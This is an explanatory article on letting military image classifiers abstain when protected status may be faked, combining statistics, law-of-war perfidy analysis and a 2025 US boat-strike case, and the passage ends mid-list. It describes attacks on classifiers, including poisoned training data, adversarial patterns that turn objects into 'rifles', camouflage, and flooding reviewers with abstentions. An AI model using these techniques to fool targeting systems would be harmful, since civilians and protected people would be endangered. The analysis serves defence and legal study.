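# Training classifiers to abstain when protected status may be feigned or hidden

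## How a classifier abstains, and what changes when an enemy controls its inputs

An image classifier is a computer program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories. Armed forces increasingly rely on such programs to make or inform decisions about targets. One use is to help distinguish military people and objects from those with protected status, the legal immunity from attack that civilians, medical units and soldiers who surrender have. Designers can let a classifier abstain, meaning it gives no label and passes the case to a fallback, such as a human reviewer or a standing rule to hold fire. Statisticians have studied this option since the 1950s, mostly for settings where nobody tries to mislead the classifier. In war, an enemy can paint a red cross on an ammunition truck or make civilians look armed. A rule for abstaining that works well on ordinary pictures may fail on pictures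 of such deceptions.

Suppose a drone films a van with a red cross on its roof on a road near the front. The classifier can return "military", "protected" or no label, and either label could be disastrous if wrong. The Malta Independent's *MOAS ambulance attacked by Russian drone while evacuating critically injured Ukrainian soldier* (2026) describes an attack in which the crew and patient narrowly escaped serious injury, though no one has reported that a classifier was involved. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) gives a fictional example of a hostile convoy being labelled protected. A surveillance system flags the convoy as medical because its transponder codes, movements and registry entry all fit. The system recommends holding fire, and minutes later the convoy releases armed drones on the defenders.

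Success at recognising vehicles is weak evidence that a classifier can judge their protected status. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), a test of publicly available models on military imagery, put cars, buses, tanks and trucks into a single class, "vehicle". A perfect score on that test would not show that a model can tell which of them may lawfully be attacked. Reading the markings correctly is not enough either, because a genuine medical transport can lose its special protection through "acts harmful to the enemy", which Jourdan (2026) discusses in *When loss of protection does not permit attack*.

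### From a picture to a label, or to none

A neural-network classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces one raw score per class. A last step, called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the van scores 3 for "protected" and 0.5 for "military", the two powers are about 20.09 and 1.65, so the probabilities are about 0.92 and 0.08. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. Even a photograph of a cow would receive probabilities for "protected" and "military", which is why separate research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to flag inputs unlike anything in the training data.

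An ordinary classifier always reports the class with the larger probability. A selective classifier, as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines it, pairs a classifier with a function that gives each input a confidence score. It reports the label if the score reaches a chosen threshold and abstains otherwise. The most common score is the top probability, which is 0.92 for the van.

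Such a system's performance is described by its coverage, the share of inputs it labels, and its selective risk, the error rate among the inputs it labels. If the drone's classifier meets 1,000 objects, labels 800 and gets 16 of those labels wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 16/800, or 2%, because the 200 abstentions are excluded. Raising the threshold usually lowers both selective risk and coverage.

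Rabanser and Papernot compare the 2% with the result of a perfect ordering, in which every case the classifier would get right has a higher score than every case it would get wrong. Suppose the same classifier would get 900 of the 1,000 objects right if it had to label them all. With a perfect ordering it could label 800 without error, so all 16 mistakes come from cases that were scored too high. Selective risk is also an average over everything labelled, so it would be 2% whether the 16 errors were military trucks mistaken for civilian ones or ambulances mistaken for military vehicles.

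### The price of abstaining

The standard way to set the threshold is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who published the work behind it in 1957 and 1970. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that the rule minimises expected loss when every abstention carries the same fixed penalty. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct label and *a* for an abstention. If the top probability is *p*, labelling the object has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, the chance of being wrong. Labelling is worthwhile when 1 − *p* is at most *a*, or equivalently when *p* is at least 1 − *a*.

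With a = 0.1, one error is as bad as ten abstentions and the threshold is 0.9. Labelling the van at 0.92 has an expected loss of 0.08, less than the 0.1 for abstaining, so the system labels it "protected". A muddier van with scores of 2 and 0.5 comes out at 0.82. Labelling it would have an expected loss of 0.18, so the system abstains. Over the 1,000 objects, the total loss is 36 (16 from errors and 20 from abstentions), compared with 100 if the classifier had labelled everything.

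With two classes, the rule is to abstain when the probability of the first class falls in a middle range. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with an abstention cost of 0.2, where the classifier abstains if that probability is between 0.2 and 0.8 and assigns a label otherwise. It makes the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96, so its probability estimates don't have to be exact as long as they fall on the correct side of each threshold.

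Equal penalties for the two errors are hard to defend here. If attacking a real ambulance carries a penalty of 20 and sparing a military vehicle a penalty of 1 (invented figures), the same reasoning gives each label its own threshold. The system should return "military" only when the probability of that label is at least 0.995, while 0.9 is still enough for "protected". Designers who would rather not assign a penalty to attacking an ambulance can instead fix a selective risk that they can accept and label as many cases as possible within it. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) treats this goal as equivalent to minimising risk at a sufficient coverage.

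### Calibration, and what it takes for granted

This arithmetic treats 0.92 as a true probability, which it is only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the cases it gives 90%, for example, nine in ten should turn out right. Heng and Soh (2025) prove in *Know When to Abstain* that if the top probability is calibrated in this way, no other score can achieve a lower selective risk at the same coverage. They add that modern neural networks tend not to be well calibrated.

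Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides all the raw scores by one number, chosen so that confidence fits a set of held-out cases. It changes how many cases clear a fixed threshold of 0.9, but has much less effect on how the cases rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot show that this ranking is what separates a real selective classifier from a perfect one. An ambulance that ranked below a disguised truck before the rescaling will normally still rank below it afterwards.

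Calibration also assumes that future cases will resemble the past ones used to set it. Heng and Soh observe that most tests of selective classifiers build in this assumption by drawing test data from the same source as the training data. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) checked how much the choice of calibration cases matters for molecules with unfamiliar structures, using the same model and test molecules in two runs. Ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time contained it 84% of the time when the calibration cases came from familiar structures, and 90% when they came from unfamiliar ones.

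Classifiers can fail much worse than that on images taken from above. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added simulated cloud to satellite and aerial images and ran 16 pretrained networks on them. Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.15 under the heaviest cloud. The models should have abstained on nearly everything, but they stayed overconfident, and abstaining on the least confident tenth of cases gained nothing. Temperature scaling on clean images did not help either. Under moderate cloud, the average gap between confidence and accuracy went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the networks trained on satellite and aerial data. Similarly, in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), removing two thirds of a video's frames changed the confidence of Google's Gemini model only modestly. Confidence that hardly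 changes when evidence is missing is a poor guide to whether to abstain when a drone can see only the roof of a van.

Unlike cloud, an enemy can study the classifier, and the simplest way to exploit it needs no technical skill. Suppose 2 of every 100 vans with red crosses in the calibration data were military. A well-calibrated classifier gives such a van a 0.98 probability of being protected, and under Chow's rule with a = 0.1 the system labels it protected. The enemy notices that vans with red crosses pass as protected and paints crosses on more of its own, until 30 in every 100 such vans are military. The pictures look the same as before, so the output is still 0.98, but the label is now right only 70% of the time. Under the same rule, the system should now abstain on all of these vans, but it can't detect the change from the images.

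The disguise rate is the share of protected-looking objects that are in fact military, and here the enemy sets it. Rabanser and Papernot use "Bayes noise" for errors on inputs that are ambiguous even to a perfect classifier, and they call it irreducible. In ordinary applications it is also roughly stable, so a designer can measure it once and plan around it. In the van example, the enemy can change it by changing the disguise rate. The example assumes a flawless disguise, but a real one may leave traces that a better model or camera could detect.

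### Disguises that matter for abstention

Feigned protection is any disguise of a military object or person as protected. (Roughly, it becomes perfidy in law when the enemy uses the resulting trust to kill, injure or capture.) *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) describes a modern version in which an army corrupts its opponent's training data so that the opponent's system classifies anyone in sunglasses as a civilian, then issues sunglasses to its own troops. Work from the Lieber Institute describes a "compliance paradox" in such cases: the more faithfully a system respects protected status, the more an enemy can gain by faking it. Abstention does not automatically remove the paradox. If the system holds fire whenever it abstains, a disguised truck can avoid attack by making the classifier uncertain enough to abstain, even if it is never labelled "protected".

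The reverse trick makes protected people or objects look military. In 2017 researchers at MIT printed a plastic turtle with a surface pattern that led Google's image classifier to label it "rifle" from many angles, with around 90% confidence. Kwik imagines the same effect on handbags near a busy market. An army might want this to draw fire away from its own soldiers, or to discredit an opponent whose weapons start killing shoppers. A rule of holding fire when in doubt protects these victims only if the classifier's confidence is low enough to trigger it. A false "rifle" at 90% is right at Chow's threshold for a = 0.1, and a slightly stronger pattern would push the confidence above it.

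Hiding an object from detection is a different problem, because a classifier cannot abstain on something it never receives. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that camouflage edited into photographs of vehicles cut detectors' average precision, a standard score for finding objects, by more than 38%. The hidden vehicles count neither as labels nor as abstentions, so coverage and selective risk could still look excellent. A designer has to address them at the detection stage, because changing the classifier's threshold cannot recover them.

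It also matters whether a disguise fools people or only the classifier. People who looked at the MIT turtle still saw a turtle, but a van with correct medical paint looks like an ambulance to the drone's software, its operator and a soldier at the roadside. The same distinction applies to signals other than images. The Lieber Institute article contrasts recognised humanitarian transponder codes with apparent noise that only the opposing system would read as a medical convoy. Patterns designed to fool machines used to be easy to spot. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) found that patches meant to hide objects from overhead detectors were on average 24% easier to detect than the objects themselves. The 2026 camouflage work tries to fix that weakness by borrowing colours and textures from the scene, so a defender should not count on the pattern looking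 odd.

### What happens after an abstention

Whether abstaining is cautious depends on what the fallback does. Suppose that, of the 200 objects on which the drone's classifier abstained, 150 are protected and 50 are military. The table compares three fallbacks, assuming that a reviewer correctly identifies 90% of each kind.

| Default after abstention | Attacks on protected objects | Military objects that go free |
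| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 0 | 50 |
| Review | 15 | 5 |
| Proceed with the attack | 150 | 0 |

Every row has 80% coverage and 2% selective risk, so a developer who reports only those two figures omits most of what a commander or a patient in an ambulance would want to know.

US policy already sets a fallback for a similar problem. Under the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a system that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits set for it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". This corresponds to the first two rows of the table. The directive also requires systems to work against "adaptive adversaries", so a fallback that an enemy can trigger at will ought to count against a design. The Congressional Research Service (2026) restated the stop-or-ask requirement in March, but the wording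 may have changed later that year. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

The fallback also determines the *a* in Chow's rule. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models that can stop partway through an answer. It assigns a value to the fallback, which may be a human expert or a stronger model, and the system quits once the expected value of continuing drops below that value. For the drone, a quick and accurate reviewer keeps *a* low and justifies abstaining over a wide range of doubt. If the reviewer has a hundred other vans in the queue, *a* is higher, and a threshold set for quiet days makes the drone abstain too often.

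An enemy can target the fallback directly. Kwik describes an army that makes its opponent's system register dozens of nonexistent civilians around a target, so that the weapon cancels its attack. He also describes attacks that only lower accuracy at random, in the hope that the owner stops trusting the system and withdraws it. A flood of abstentions could plausibly have the same effect, by overwhelming the reviewers until someone switches the system off or stops it from referring cases to them.

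Human review helps most against patterns that fool only the classifier, since a person who sees the turtle can correct the label at once. If a van is convincingly painted as a medical vehicle, a reviewer looking through the drone's camera sees the same image as the classifier and has no obvious reason to do better. The reviewer in the table, who is right nine times in ten, would need other information, such as from a radio call to the van or a second look when its doors open.

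## Legal analysis and case reports of feigned protected status

International law bans only some of the disguises that would fool both a classifier and its human reviewer. The main rule, Article 37 of Additional Protocol I (a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions), forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. An army that paints a red cross on an ammunition truck violates Article 38, which prohibits misuse of the emblem, but it violates Article 37 only if several more conditions hold.

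### What counts as perfidy

The act must invite the adversary's confidence. The treaty's examples include pretending to surrender, faking wounds, posing as a civilian and wearing United Nations uniforms. An analysis on the legal site Just Security cites an expert manual on air warfare that gives another example, civilian markings on a military plane.

That confidence must be a belief that the law protects the adversary or obliges him to protect someone else. A gunner who holds fire because he sees a red cross has that belief, but one who sees only bushes because the truck is under a net does not. Camouflage is therefore a lawful ruse, and Article 37 lists it with decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Kwik points out that the same air warfare manual counts "false electronic, optical or acoustic means to deceive the enemy" as ruses, which fits many of the patterns that people have designed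 against classifiers. A pattern that makes a tank vanish from a detector's output looks like ordinary camouflage, while one that makes the tank register as an ambulance may be perfidious. A laboratory test that scores both as "tank missed" doesn't distinguish between them.

Perfidy also requires that the deceiver intend to betray the confidence at the time of inviting it. A soldier who surrenders sincerely, then grabs a rifle an hour later, did not surrender perfidiously. Pictures don't show intent, so nobody could label training images "perfidious" by looking at them. A van with a false red cross looks the same in drone footage whether it is carrying gunmen to an ambush or spare parts to a depot. Someone who later learned what the van was carrying could label it "military" in either case.

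Finally, the betrayal has to lead to death, injury or capture. According to a commentary reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, the acts listed under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, count only if they result in killing or wounding. Corn, a former US Army adviser on the law of war, argues in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* that this requirement weakens deterrence, since a fighter who feigns protection but fails to hurt anyone has not committed the offence. He wants the law to recognise an attempt. He adds that non-state armed groups also lack the other main incentive to comply. State soldiers who distinguish themselves from civilians can gain immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war, but members of these groups cannot, however they dress.

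An ammunition truck that uses a red cross to get past a drone and hurts nobody on the way may therefore fall outside Article 37. Kwik uses the term "simple perfidy" for betrayals that bring a military benefit without death, injury or capture. These cases matter just as much to a classifier's designer, because every such truck raises the disguise rate. Even a complete count of Article 37 perfidy cases would underestimate how many protected-looking vehicles are military.

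The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol. White, Kwik and Velenczei, writing for the Lieber Institute in June 2026, note that both states dispute how much harm the ban covers. Customary law still binds them, and Just Security describes universal agreement that it forbids killing or wounding by perfidy. The Protocol also forbids its parties from capturing an adversary by perfidy. Luring a patrol to a fake ambulance and taking it prisoner would therefore breach Article 37, but it would not clearly breach the rule that the United States accepts. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual otherwise defines perfidy in nearly the same words as the Protocol, and its examples include feigning civilian status and then attacking.

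### A strike from an aircraft that looked civilian

A recent US attack shows how hard these conditions are to apply, even with video and months of debate among specialists. No one has reported that a classifier was involved, and the people under attack judged the aircraft by eye.

On 2 September 2025, US special operations forces attacked a speedboat carrying 11 men in the Caribbean. The Trump administration said the boat was smuggling drugs. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) describes how two men survived the first missile and drifted on a piece of the hull for about 45 minutes before a second missile killed them. The strike began a campaign of more than 65 attacks over the following year.

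The disguise became public in January 2026, when Savage, Schmitt and colleagues reported in *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane* that the aircraft had no military markings and carried its weapons inside the fuselage. Their sources said it was not the usual military grey. The Washington Post's *U.S. plane used in boat strike was made to look like civilian* added that it belonged to a fleet of crewed Air Force planes in civilian paint and was already painted that way before the operation. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported in *Military plane part of secretive, classified fleet* that CNN's sources also described civilian paint and said lawmakers had begun asking about the plane in briefings in September 2025.

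The summary at the top of Flying's *Pentagon Used Disguised Aircraft to Strike Alleged Drug Boat* describes the plane as "military gray but no markings". This is probably a mistake, since three news organisations with their own sources agree that it looked civilian. Nobody has publicly confirmed the type of aircraft. One possibility is what looked like a modified military Boeing 737, white with a blue stripe, that amateur plane-spotters photographed in the US Virgin Islands in early September. Another is the Navy's P-8A patrol plane, which is mostly white and also based on the 737.

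The Times and the Post agree that the plane's transponder, a radio device that identifies an aircraft to others, was broadcasting a military identity. The men on the boat probably had no equipment to receive it. A system with a camera and a receiver would have had conflicting evidence about the aircraft, and so a reason to abstain, while a camera alone would have shown what looked like a civilian plane.

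It is unclear whether the plane invited the crew's confidence in its protected status. Officials who saw or heard about the surveillance video told Savage and colleagues that the plane flew low enough for the crew to see it, and that the boat then turned back towards Venezuela. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, said that it would be a war crime if the paint tricked the crew into failing to flee or surrender. *Perfidious planes?* (2026), a post on Duke University's Lawfire blog, instead takes the turn as evidence that the crew saw a threat. The post also cites an earlier Times article in which a source said that those aboard had "spotted a military aircraft". If so, the paint did not deceive them. But the men all died, so no one can ask them what they saw, and a crew with something to hide might turn back at the sight of any low-flying plane.

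The same post distinguishes between looking civilian and looking protected, a difference that designers of classifiers could easily miss. Drug traffickers fly business jets, and if the crew took the plane for one of their own side's, they believed it was friendly, not that it was legally protected. The label "civilian aircraft" has the same ambiguity, because a plane of civilian design can be a lawful target when an enemy uses it for military purposes.

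Most of the legal argument concerns intent. Just Security concludes that the attack would not have been perfidy even in an armed conflict, because US forces had little to gain from the disguise. They could strike such boats at will, and reports did not indicate that the crews had weapons that could threaten an aircraft. *Perfidious planes?* adds that a pilot who wanted to pass as a civilian would hardly broadcast a military identity. The older paint job also suggests that nobody chose the colours for this boat.

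These arguments are reasonable but not conclusive. Forces often take precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and this was the first strike of the campaign, so there was no record of easy successes to go by. According to the Post, the fleet exists for situations in which the usual grey paint would be a disadvantage, and someone chose a plane from it. Todd Huntley, a former military lawyer who advised special operations forces, told the Post that arming such a plane for self-defence would be lawful, but using it to attack while relying on its civilian look would be perfidy.

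Just Security also raises the possibility that the drugs and the boat were the target and the deaths were incidental, in which case the intent to kill by deception might be missing. A secret Justice Department opinion, as Turse describes it, treats the drugs as the lawful target. Other reporting is hard to reconcile with this view. The Post had earlier reported that, before the operation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved killing the passengers. The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026) cites testimony by the regional commander, General Francis Donovan, that target selection depends partly on whether the people aboard belong to a designated group, which would be an odd criterion if the campaign were aimed only at cargo.

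All of this assumes an armed conflict, which Just Security denies existed. It argues that the law of perfidy therefore did not apply, but that the strike was still unlawful because it violated the right to life. Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) likewise calls the attacks extrajudicial executions. It adds that even if the US were at war, as the administration claims, US military doctrine prohibits perfidy.

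A separate rule might have been easier to apply because it does not require proof of what the pilots or planners intended. In a war between states, only military aircraft may carry out attacks, and most of the manuals that Just Security reviews require such aircraft to bear military markings. Where the rule applies, missing markings are enough to show a violation. Its extension to conflicts with armed groups is less settled.

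No official inquiry appears to have published a finding on the disguise. The Pentagon told the Times that its aircraft go through a process to ensure that they comply with the law of armed conflict. In May 2026 its inspector general announced a review of whether the boat strikes followed the military's six-phase targeting procedure, but Newsday (2026) reported that the review would not examine the strikes' legality. The Lead Inspector General listed no completed oversight reports on the operation for the quarter ending 30 June. According to *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026), a Pentagon report in August claimed that the strikes had killed no civilians.

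One well-documented strike also cannot establish a disguise rate. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many civilian-looking planes flew low over boats that month and how many of them belonged to a military, and nobody has published either number.

### Can a machine be deceived?

Article 37 refers to leading an adversary to "believe" something, but it is unclear whether anyone believes anything when the only observer is a classifier. In a 2024 article, Kwik favored the view that the provision refers to a human, arguing that machines cannot be fooled because they only execute their programming. He thought the case for perfidy was stronger if a human operator cancelled a strike after the system's output misled them.

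On this reading, whether the enemy has committed perfidy could depend on what happens after a classifier abstains. Suppose a disguised convoy makes a classifier abstain. If a human reviewer then mistakes the convoy for a medical one and spares it, the disguise has deceived a person, and a deadly ambush by the convoy would be perfidious. If the system instead holds fire automatically, the same ambush might not be perfidious. It would be strange for an army to lose legal protection against trickery because it chose the more cautious default.

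White, Kwik and Velenczei defend a functional reading instead, although Kwik has also put his name to the opposing view. They ask whether the signal caused a person or a machine to act as the law requires towards something protected. Their definition of perfidy between AI systems has four parts: one side simulates a protected cue, the simulation is designed to exploit the other side's recognition system, that system complies (for example, by withholding fire), and the deceiver uses this restraint to cause human harm. The relevant intent is that of the people who design, deploy or direct the deceiving system. The definition excludes tactics that a learning system discovers on its own and that nobody foresaw.

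Their scenario of the false medical convoy has no human observer. The convoy consists of uncrewed carriers, and a second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the surveillance system's label and withholds fire. This is probably not perfidy on the human-belief reading, because nobody formed a belief about the convoy before the drones appeared. It is perfidy on the functional reading, because the false signals caused the weapons system to withhold fire, which let the attackers kill.

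Their main argument for the functional reading is the compliance paradox from the previous section. Suppose a system spares 95% of the vehicles that look medical. If an enemy sends 100 well-disguised trucks past it, 95 get through. If the system spared only 60%, 60 would get through. The army could reduce the enemy's gain by making its system spare fewer vehicles marked with red crosses, but the system would then fail to spare 40 of every 100 real ambulances instead of 5. They argue that states would have a strong incentive to make that trade if the law did not prohibit this kind of deception.

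Feeling no pity or stress does not necessarily make machines harder to trick than soldiers. A system that applies a rule consistently is predictable, so an enemy can probe it to learn what triggers restraint. A trick that works once may then work against every copy of the system. A tired soldier who treats two identical ambulances differently applies the law less reliably, but his actions are also harder for an enemy to predict.

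The functional reading also has problems. The Rome Statute requires courts to construe crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy, so "believe" is hard to stretch in a criminal trial, whatever its purpose. Intent to feign protection is also hard to prove. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik notes that an army whose soldiers go unharmed in patterned sunglasses may not know whether the opponent's system is labelling them Red Cross staff or failing to see soldiers. A state could also claim that its own system found the trick by accident. White, Kwik and Velenczei accept that testing such a claim would probably require forensic access to that system.

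The functional reading seems to explain the rule's purpose better, though it is still a scholarly proposal. Adopting it would not change any picture the classifier receives. It might lower the disguise rate if enemies fear punishment, but designers have no basis yet for estimating by how much.

### When fooling a classifier is itself an attack

Deceptions that make civilians look military raise a different legal question, because the victims are not the ones deceived. In a fictional example from Kwik, an occupier's automatic sentry guns kill dozens of people coming home from market in an occupied town, all carrying turtle figurines that a vendor gave away that morning. The occupier's enemy, borrowing an idea from the MIT turtle, had made the figurines so that the guns would recognise them as rifles and fire at the civilians.

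Kwik lists six military uses for countermeasures against AI. His 2024 journal article gives a test for when such a countermeasure itself counts as an attack. The table applies this test to the six uses.

| Use | Kwik's example | Is it an attack? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding one's own forces | Patches make soldiers invisible to an autonomous tank | Generally no |
| Giving one's own forces a protected label | Sunglasses make soldiers register as Red Cross staff | Generally no, but possibly perfidy |
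| Causing friendly fire | A tank learns from corrupted data to see its own side's tanks as hostile | Yes |
| Turning fire on civilians | Turtle figurines register as rifles | Yes |
| Exploiting the rules on targeting | Dozens of imaginary civilians appear around a military asset | Generally no, but possibly human shielding |
| Destroying trust in the system | Apparent malfunctions make the owner withdraw it | Yes, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable |

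The test depends on what the countermeasure's author wanted or could foresee. If the author wants the system to shoot at someone, handing out the figurines is an attack, and an attack on civilians violates Article 51(2) of the Protocol. An author may also not care where the shots land, as long as they land elsewhere. Kwik's example is the false intelligence that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. He would call such a deception an attack if death, injury or damage was reasonably foreseeable.

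Here Kwik goes further than the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 statement of the law by a group of experts. Under the manual, whoever manipulates the system takes on an attacker's duties if they intend it to strike civilians or fire indiscriminately, but apparently not if they merely foresee indiscriminate fire. Kwik objects that the system's owner often can't detect the manipulation before the shooting starts, so if only the owner has to weigh the danger to civilians, nobody who knows about the danger has to weigh it.

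Foreseeability depends partly on timing. Someone who corrupts training data a month before the owner decides where to use the system can hardly predict who will be in front of it. The effects of a hidden trigger that the enemy can activate on the day the system is used are much more likely to be foreseeable. The "no" answers in the table are also open to dispute. Some lawyers count serious interference with military operations as an attack even when it makes a weapon less violent. Kwik's first instinct is that the imaginary civilians are not human shields, because no real person is in danger, but he accepts that there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

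If the countermeasure is classed as an attack, the party using it must distinguish civilians from military targets, weigh civilian harm and take precautions. Under Article 51(8), one side's violations never cancel the other side's duties to civilians, so the system's owner must still monitor its systems and intervene when they go wrong. Kwik limits this responsibility to manipulations that the owner could foresee and identify. Published research on fooling classifiers presumably widens that category, and an army that has read it would find it harder to justify using a sentry gun that cannot abstain.

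### The benefit of the doubt

The Protocol also contains rules for cases of doubt, which are the closest it comes to an instruction about abstaining. Article 50(1) requires an attacker to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) requires an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is making an effective contribution to military action to presume that it is not. Neither article expressly covers a military ambulance, whose protection comes from separate rules on medical transports.

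This partly settles which of the previous section's fallbacks to use. If doubt about civilian status remains, the attacker cannot lawfully proceed by default. Review comes before the presumption, since Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. A drone that can circle for another five minutes should normally do so, and it should hold fire if doubt remains.

States disagree about how much doubt triggers the rule. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that Article 50(1) applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available information, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. In its manual, the Pentagon used to deny that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. Under the July 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected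 unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that an attacker must hold back when it is not reasonable to believe that the potential target is a combatant.

None of these formulas gives a numerical threshold for doubt. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives each of 1,000 people a 0.9 probability of being a fighter. Attacking all of them would mean attacking about 100 civilians. A lawyer could argue that a one-in-ten chance of being a civilian is obviously doubt, or that it falls short of "substantial" doubt, and the text of Article 50(1) gives no basis for choosing between these readings. At 0.995, the expected number of civilians is 5, but the same disagreement remains. Chow's rule would produce a threshold, but only after someone had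 specified numerically how bad each kind of mistake is, which the Protocol doesn't do.

Legal doubt also depends on the attacker's whole assessment, and the classifier's score is only one part of that. If a commander hears that someone is handing out strange figurines at the market, a 99% "rifle" classification from the sentry gun should no longer remove the doubt. A threshold on the score alone can't account for that report unless an operator can lower the system's confidence or order it to abstain on everyone near the market.

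Information of this kind can also work against protected people. If intelligence shows that 30% of the vans with civilian markings on a road are carrying ammunition, a van picked at random is still probably civilian, and the presumption clearly protects it. If the share rises to 95%, some commanders would say that no doubt remains, although 5 of every 100 vans are still civilian. By repainting more vans, the enemy can raise the estimated probability that a genuine civilian's van is military, bringing it closer to whatever threshold the attacker has chosen.

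## Proofs about abstaining on inputs chosen by an adversary

The law gives no numerical threshold for doubt, but mathematicians can prove limits on how often a classifier that abstains by a given rule will be wrong. Some of these limits hold even against an adversary who has the training data and the program's code. Laboratory tests can't provide this guarantee because they cover only the attacks that were tried. But the proofs assume that the image determines the true label, which may not hold if a van has been painted convincingly to feign protected status.

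### Small changes to a picture

The most studied attacks alter an ordinary picture slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. Building classifiers that label adversarial examples correctly is hard, and Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that building ones that detect them and abstain is not much easier. Many researchers have tried detection because it looks like the easier task.

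The proof needs a measure of distance between pictures, such as the largest change to any one pixel. An ordinary classifier is robust at distance 4 on a picture if it correctly labels every picture within distance 4, including the original. Tramèr uses a looser standard for a detector, which is a classifier that can abstain. The detector must label the original picture correctly, but it may either give the right label or abstain on each altered picture within that distance.

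Suppose an army has a detector that is robust at distance 8. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that never abstains and is robust at distance 4. The new classifier runs the detector on each picture and copies its label if there is one. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches all pictures within distance 4 for one that the detector labels, and copies that label.

If the enemy alters a picture of an ambulance by 4, the search must succeed, because the original picture lies within distance 4 of the altered one and the detector labels it correctly. The search might find some other picture first. That picture is at most 4 from the altered one, which is at most 4 from the original, so by the triangle inequality it is at most 8 from the original. The detector is robust at that distance and did not abstain, so its label must be "protected".

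The conversion also works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at distance 4 into a detector. The detector runs the classifier on the picture it receives, then searches within distance 4 for any picture that the classifier labels differently. It abstains if it finds one. Suppose the enemy alters the ambulance picture by 8 and the detector returns "military". The classifier must then label everything within 4 of the altered picture "military". But the picture halfway between the original and the altered one is within 4 of both, and a robust classifier labels it "protected". This is a contradiction, so the detector cannot have made that mistake. The drawback is that the detector also abstains on unaltered pictures on which the classifier was not robust.

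So the option to abstain roughly doubles the size of the changes that a system can withstand, and no more. Both searches would take impossibly long with a real neural network, but neither needs extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. He gives the example of a hypothetical detector that either abstains or is right on 90% of small colour photographs after changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Such a detector would imply a slow classifier that is right on 90% after changes of up to 4 levels, when the best known classifier managed about 79%. A buyer has as much reason to doubt the detector as to doubt a classifier with that record-breaking score. The argument does not prove that such a detector is impossible, but 12 of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked implied classifiers far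 better than any then known.

His definition counts every abstention on an altered picture as a success, even if the picture shows an ammunition truck and the fallback is to hold fire.

The theorem also does not cover changes whose measure of size violates the triangle inequality. Researchers usually measure a sticker or patch by the area it covers, and Tramèr notes that this measure does violate it. Paint on the side of a truck is more like a patch than like a faint change to every pixel, so the theorem may not cover it.

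Tramèr compares his result to error-correcting codes, which protect messages against noise. A code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many, because its valid messages are far enough apart. Similarly, a detector can be robust at distance 8 on both an ambulance picture and a truck picture only if the two are more than 8 apart, and painting the truck to look like an ambulance reduces that distance.

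### Any input, in a batch

An adversary who uses paint to feign or hide protected status can make large changes. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the adversary choose any inputs, including ones that look nothing like the training data.

Any rule that the designer fixes in advance can fail completely against such an enemy. Suppose a classifier confidently mislabels one truck picture in 10,000, perhaps because of an odd tarpaulin. If the enemy finds that picture and sends only trucks that look like it, the error rate rises from 0.01% to 100%. Better training or a higher threshold for abstaining can reduce the number of such pictures, but neither solves the problem unless it removes every confident mistake, because the enemy needs only one.

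Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the system see a batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides where to abstain. A repeated trick can show up in the batch even if each picture looks normal by itself. They illustrate this with points on a line, where the true rule labels one unknown interval positive and everything else negative. Suppose all the training points are negative. A test point in a gap between training points is probably negative too, but the positive interval might lie in that gap. If the gap holds two test points, calling them negative risks two errors, but if it holds 500, the system should abstain on all of them.

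Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other kinds of rule. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled training pictures.
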